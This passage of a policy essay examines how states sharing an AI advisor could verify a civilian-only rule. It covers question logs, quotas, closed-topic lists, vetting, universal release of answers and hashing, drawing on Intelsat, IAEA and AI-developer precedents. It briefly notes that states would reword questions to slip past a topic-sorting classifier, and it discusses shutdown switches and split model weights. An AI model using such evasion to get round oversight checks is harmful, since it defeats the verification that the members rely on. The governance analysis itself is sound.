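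All three questions comply with this rule as long as they appear in the log. The car maker's and the missile maker's entries about the alloy would differ only in the time and the asker's name. A government might still hold back if it expects other members to read its questions one day, and the log would help them work out afterwards where a new weapon came from.

### Equal quotas

If the members allow 3,000 questions a year, or 1,000 for each state, an inspector only has to count the entries under each name, and a state breaks the rule when it asks its 1,001st question. Each of the three test questions counts as one, whatever its purpose, so B could use its whole quota on missile alloys without a breach. The members would also have to choose the limit without any natural threshold to guide them.

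The states might also disagree about what "equal" means. If B has 50 million people, A has 40 million and C has 10 million, B could complain that 1,000 questions each gives it a fifth as many questions per person as C. Half of the 3,000 questions could instead be split evenly among the states and half by population, which would give B 1,250, A 1,100 and C 650. Inspectors could verify either division equally well.

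Governments have accepted metering of a shared system before, through Intelsat, an international organisation that owned communications satellites. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), each member government, or the telecommunications body it chose, held a share of the investment that matched its percentage of all use, subject to a minimum. Charges for a given type of use were the same for everyone. To divide costs this way, Intelsat had to know how much each member used the satellites, but not what people said over them. A quota on an advisor could work in roughly the same way, dividing a scarce resource fairly, but members would need some other rule for military use.

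### A list of closed topics

A list of closed topics limits what states may ask about. An inspector would compare logged questions with the list, and an answer on a closed topic would be a breach.

This requires judging a question's subject, which is easier than judging its purpose. Two officials who don't know who asked can compare the question with the list and see whether they agree, but the text may not show the asker's purpose. The IAEA took a similar approach when it banned nuclear explosive devices in its agreements after India's 1974 test.

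How much judgment remains depends on the wording of the list:

| Closed topic | Alloy | Ocean sound | Wheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design of weapons | Open | Open | Open |
| Anything useful to armed forces | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Alloys above a stated strength for their weight, and methods of locating sounds under water | Closed above the limit | Closed | Open |
| Anything asked for a military purpose | Depends on the asker | Depends on the asker | Depends on the asker |

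The first wording lets the missile maker ask about panels, and the second closes nearly every topic, since armies also need ordinary goods such as bread. The fourth repeats the civilian-only rule. Inspectors could check the third mostly by reading, but it would also deny answers to car makers and whale biologists. Closing a topic does the least harm when the topic has few civilian uses. Hardly anyone outside a weapons programme needs to know how to compress a plutonium core with explosives, so members could close that topic and lose almost nothing.

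An official has to use judgment again when a question only partly concerns a closed topic. Suppose the members have closed the topic of locating sounds under water. B's navy could ask how temperature bends sound in the sea, and then how to locate a source from the times at which four sensors detect it. The first is a standard question in oceanography, and the second could come from somebody who studies earthquakes. The official has to decide whether either question belongs to the closed topic, and the easiest way is to ask why B wants the answer. If the members add an exception for whale research, they make purpose part of the list itself.

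Members could reasonably reply that an arbitrary boundary is still fair if it is the same for everyone, as with the IAEA's line at 20 per cent enrichment. But a boundary between topics is harder to apply consistently than an enrichment level, which laboratories can measure, because readers may disagree about what a question concerns. Members could test this beforehand by having officials from each state separately sort the same 200 sample questions. They could then reword or drop any topic on which the officials often disagreed.

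A topic list also requires somebody to read the questions. If inspectors read a random sample, they can use the same formula as for cans of plutonium. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and five are on closed topics. Inspectors would have to read 369 entries for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If only one entry were on a closed topic, they would have to read 900 for the same chance. A state may need only one forbidden answer, so members who relied on this rule would probably have to let inspectors, or software, read everything.

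### Rules on military use in shared satellites

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, proposes the satellite organisation Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. It argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

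The Intelsat agreement banned military use only for specialised services, such as radio navigation, weather observation and space research. Members could ask to use the satellites for these services "other than for military purposes", and the ban also covered any separate satellites that Intelsat might provide for them. Intelsat's main job was to carry public telecommunications, such as telephone calls, telex messages and television, and the agreement attached no such condition to those.

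It also did not provide for inspectors to find out whether a specialised service was military. Instead, the assembly of member governments had to authorise these services at the planning stage, either case by case or through general rules. Each government had one vote, and decisions of substance needed two-thirds of those voting. Members could therefore examine a proposed weather service once, before anybody built it, but they could not have examined every telephone call.

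In practice, the public service carried military traffic. In *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"*, a review of how the United States had applied these terms, the Washington lawyer Gantt (2003) reports that private and government communications travelled together and were for all practical purposes indistinguishable. He takes the limited ban as a sign that the governments did not mean to exclude "non-aggressive" military use. That reading suited the United States, which had argued for it, but the text supports him, because the drafters excluded military purposes for only one kind of service.

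Inmarsat, which provided satellite communications to ships, had a broader rule in its convention, which required it to act exclusively for peaceful purposes. *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (Auckenthaler, 1995), written by the organisation's general counsel at the time, explains that Inmarsat once took this to mean that a ship involved in armed conflict could make only distress, safety and other humanitarian calls. Inmarsat later decided that forces acting under the UN Security Council could use the system even while fighting. The same call from a warship could therefore change from a breach to a permitted use without any change to the convention's wording on peaceful purposes.

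The partners in the International Space Station could not agree on what "peaceful purposes" meant. According to Gantt, they settled this in 1988 by letting each partner decide for the modules it provided. States sharing an advisor could likewise each judge their own questions, but they would then have to trust each other's word that the questions were civilian.

Forethought's more detailed proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), does not include a civilian-only rule. Its author calls it work in progress and probably wrong in many specifics. It names nine founding countries and gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes. Members would need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a limit that inspectors could check with compute accounting. The limits on use are promises that the project would aim to prevent "destructive or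 destabilising applications" and that nobody would use the AI to violate the sovereignty of outside countries that kept to the training limit.

The proposal would treat constraints on the AI's behavior as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If a list of closed topics counted as such a constraint, the United States could not adopt the list alone, but it could block any change to it. The drafters of a real agreement would have to decide whether a country with that much power over the list should also host half of the machines, as the proposal suggests.

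### Vetting the person who asks

AI developers already face a version of the alloy problem in cybersecurity. A company testing its own defences and a criminal trying to get past them may both ask how to exploit the same flaw, so developers check who is asking.

Under OpenAI's Daybreak programme, approved security teams get fewer refusals but may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access. For the middle level, which covers authorised break-in tests, in-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Firms that test other companies' systems can qualify with evidence such as a recognised accreditation. The top level, for testing systems such as power grids, allows at most 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews applicants with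 the US government. Its *Usage Policy* also mentions a similar programme for the life sciences.

Permission is easier to check than intention, because a reviewer can ask to see the document in which a computer system's owner authorised a test. This check depends on the system having an owner. No comparable owner can authorise work on a microphone that might pick up whales or submarines, or on strengthening a metal panel. Documents are also weaker evidence when the applicant is a government, because it issues the permits and company registrations that would support its own request.

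The developers still use judgment. OpenAI weighs "the intended use case" when it decides whom to approve. It may still block an approved user's request if the request looks offensive or, in the words of its troubleshooting guide, "too ambiguous to safely complete". OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks whether an applicant is a government body or works for one, and says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Anthropic prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent", which can stop only users who state their intent.

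A company can run a system like this because its customers have accepted that the company decides who gets access. Anthropic, for example, may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. A member state that had paid for a third of a shared advisor would expect reasons for losing access, and the reason would often be that the other members did not believe its use was civilian.

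Governments could vet users' nationality instead of their purpose. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off all its customers, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). A company can check nationality from a passport, although Anthropic evidently could not sort its customers that quickly. Nationality is also a very weak indication of whether somebody wants a car door or a missile.

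### Releasing every answer to all members

Under the last rule, each answer goes to A, B and C at the same time. An inspector would check that all three hold the same list of codes. An answer that one state received and another did not would be a breach. The inspector would not have to judge purpose or even subject. As with the log, the comparison covers only answers that the machines recorded.

The members wanted a civilian-only rule because they feared another state would get ahead in secret, and this rule addresses that fear. If B's missile maker asks about alloys, engineers in A and C receive the same answer that day. B may still gain more, because it has the factories to use the answer and perhaps unpublished research to combine with it. But A and C know what B has learned and can prepare.

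The ocean question is harder. Suppose C's biologists ask it in good faith, and B has twelve submarines while C has none. The answer makes B's submarines easier to find, and the release gives it to A's navy. C has harmed B without any military purpose, so even inspectors who knew C's intentions would find no breach of a civilian-only rule. B would probably have preferred to close the topic. If the advisor explains how to make a weapon, release also means that three governments learn it instead of one, so the members would probably need a short list of closed topics as well.

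The wheat question is the most harmless of the three, but it causes the most trouble here. If C learns that its harvest will fail and it must import 2 million tonnes, grain traders in A and B may learn it too and raise their prices. An increase of $20 a tonne would cost C $40 million. A hostile neighbour could also learn from the forecast when a blockade would hurt most. C would probably not ask, and would lose one of the ordinary civilian benefits it joined for.

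The members could delay the release by six months, so that C had time to buy its wheat. But B's missile maker would also have the alloy to itself for six months. To give wheat a longer delay than alloys, the members would have to sort questions by subject, which has the same difficulties as a topic list. For most commercial research, it may be better for the asker to file a patent before the release.

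### Asking through others

A state that has used up its quota can have a friendly member ask its questions. Developers already restrict this kind of indirect access. OpenAI forbids approved users to resell or share their access. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models for customers if it has approved the service separately, the firm's own staff review the work, and the customers never query the model themselves.

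How much this matters depends on the rule. Vetting fails if an approved asker passes the answer to somebody who would not have been approved. Under a quota, C can give some of its questions to B, but each one leaves C with one fewer, so the total stays at 3,000. The members could accept that as a trade. A list of closed topics applies to whoever asks, so B gains nothing by sending a forbidden question through C. Under the release rule, B would receive C's answer anyway, so it could gain only by hiding its interest in the subject.

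The members could also hold each state responsible for every question its ministries, companies and universities ask. An inspector would then not need to trace a question to a particular office. A state outside the arrangement could still get answers through a member, and the log would show only the member's name.

### Answers that outlast the rule

B's car maker may ask about the alloy in good faith and sell the recipe to a missile maker five years later. Inspectors cannot track a recipe from one company to another with instruments, as they can uranium. If the members forbid later military use, they must watch B's factories and go back to judging purposes.

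Members could make the rule apply only to the moment of asking. B would then not break the rule when the recipe reached the missile maker, because the question was lawful when the car maker asked it. This keeps the rule verifiable but gives up much of what "civilian use only" was supposed to mean. Members should keep the log for decades, because it could later show that B had received the recipe. But they could not take the recipe back, and closing the topic after seeing the missile would only prevent new questions.

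### Secrets in the log

A log of everything a government has asked would be a valuable target for spies, because questions reveal what a ministry is working on and what it cannot do by itself. The industrial states raised a similar objection to nuclear inspections in 1970 and 1971.

Hashing solves part of the problem, because each state could keep the text of its own questions and circulate only the hashes, which would be enough to check a log or a quota. Anthropic plans a related arrangement for its cyber programme. It requires users to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, but says eligible organisations will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control.

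Members couldn't check questions against a topic list using hashes alone, because a hash doesn't show whether a question was about submarines. They could appoint a small staff bound to secrecy to read the questions, or have software on a jointly guarded machine sort them and report only "open" or "closed". The software would expose less, but it could misclassify some questions, and states would word their questions to get past it. Members would have to test it regularly on questions whose classification they had already agreed on.

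The release rule offers no protection, because its purpose is openness. A state could still keep a sensitive project away from the advisor, and the other members may accept this if the project is military.

### When the members cannot verify

Members could borrow the IAEA Board's finding that it is "not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred. If B refused to give inspectors the text behind 20 codes, or the device that records outgoing traffic failed for a month, the members could find that they were unable to verify the log, without claiming that B had asked about missiles. After a refusal, B could clear itself by producing text that matched the 20 codes.

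Such a finding is useful only if the members can usually verify the rule. Iran's case stood out because the IAEA can draw a favourable conclusion for most other states. If the members of a shared advisor applied the finding to the purposes of questions, it would be true of everybody, because they could not verify that C's whale research was only about whales or that A's car door work was only about car doors. It would therefore give them no reason to treat B differently. They could reasonably use it for missing log entries, exceeded quotas and unreleased answers, and for closed topics if they had agreed on who reads the questions.

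Iran's complaint about the attacks on its plants showed that they would also need a rule for gaps the accused state did not cause. If the recording device in A's building fails, A should have to explain the failure, even if the missing month of records covers B's questions.

The penalty could be quicker than any the IAEA has, because the members could cut B off from the advisor until it produced the records, without going to the Security Council. They would find it harder to act against A, which hosts the machines and could keep using them. Forethought's proposal addresses this by spreading data centres among the founding countries and giving the leaders of each a switch that shuts them down. It would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that two-thirds would have to agree to unlock them. The switches would let B and C stop A, but either could also shut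 down the advisor for everyone over a dispute about a missing month. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to help set controls on AI, "rather than having something that gets imposed".
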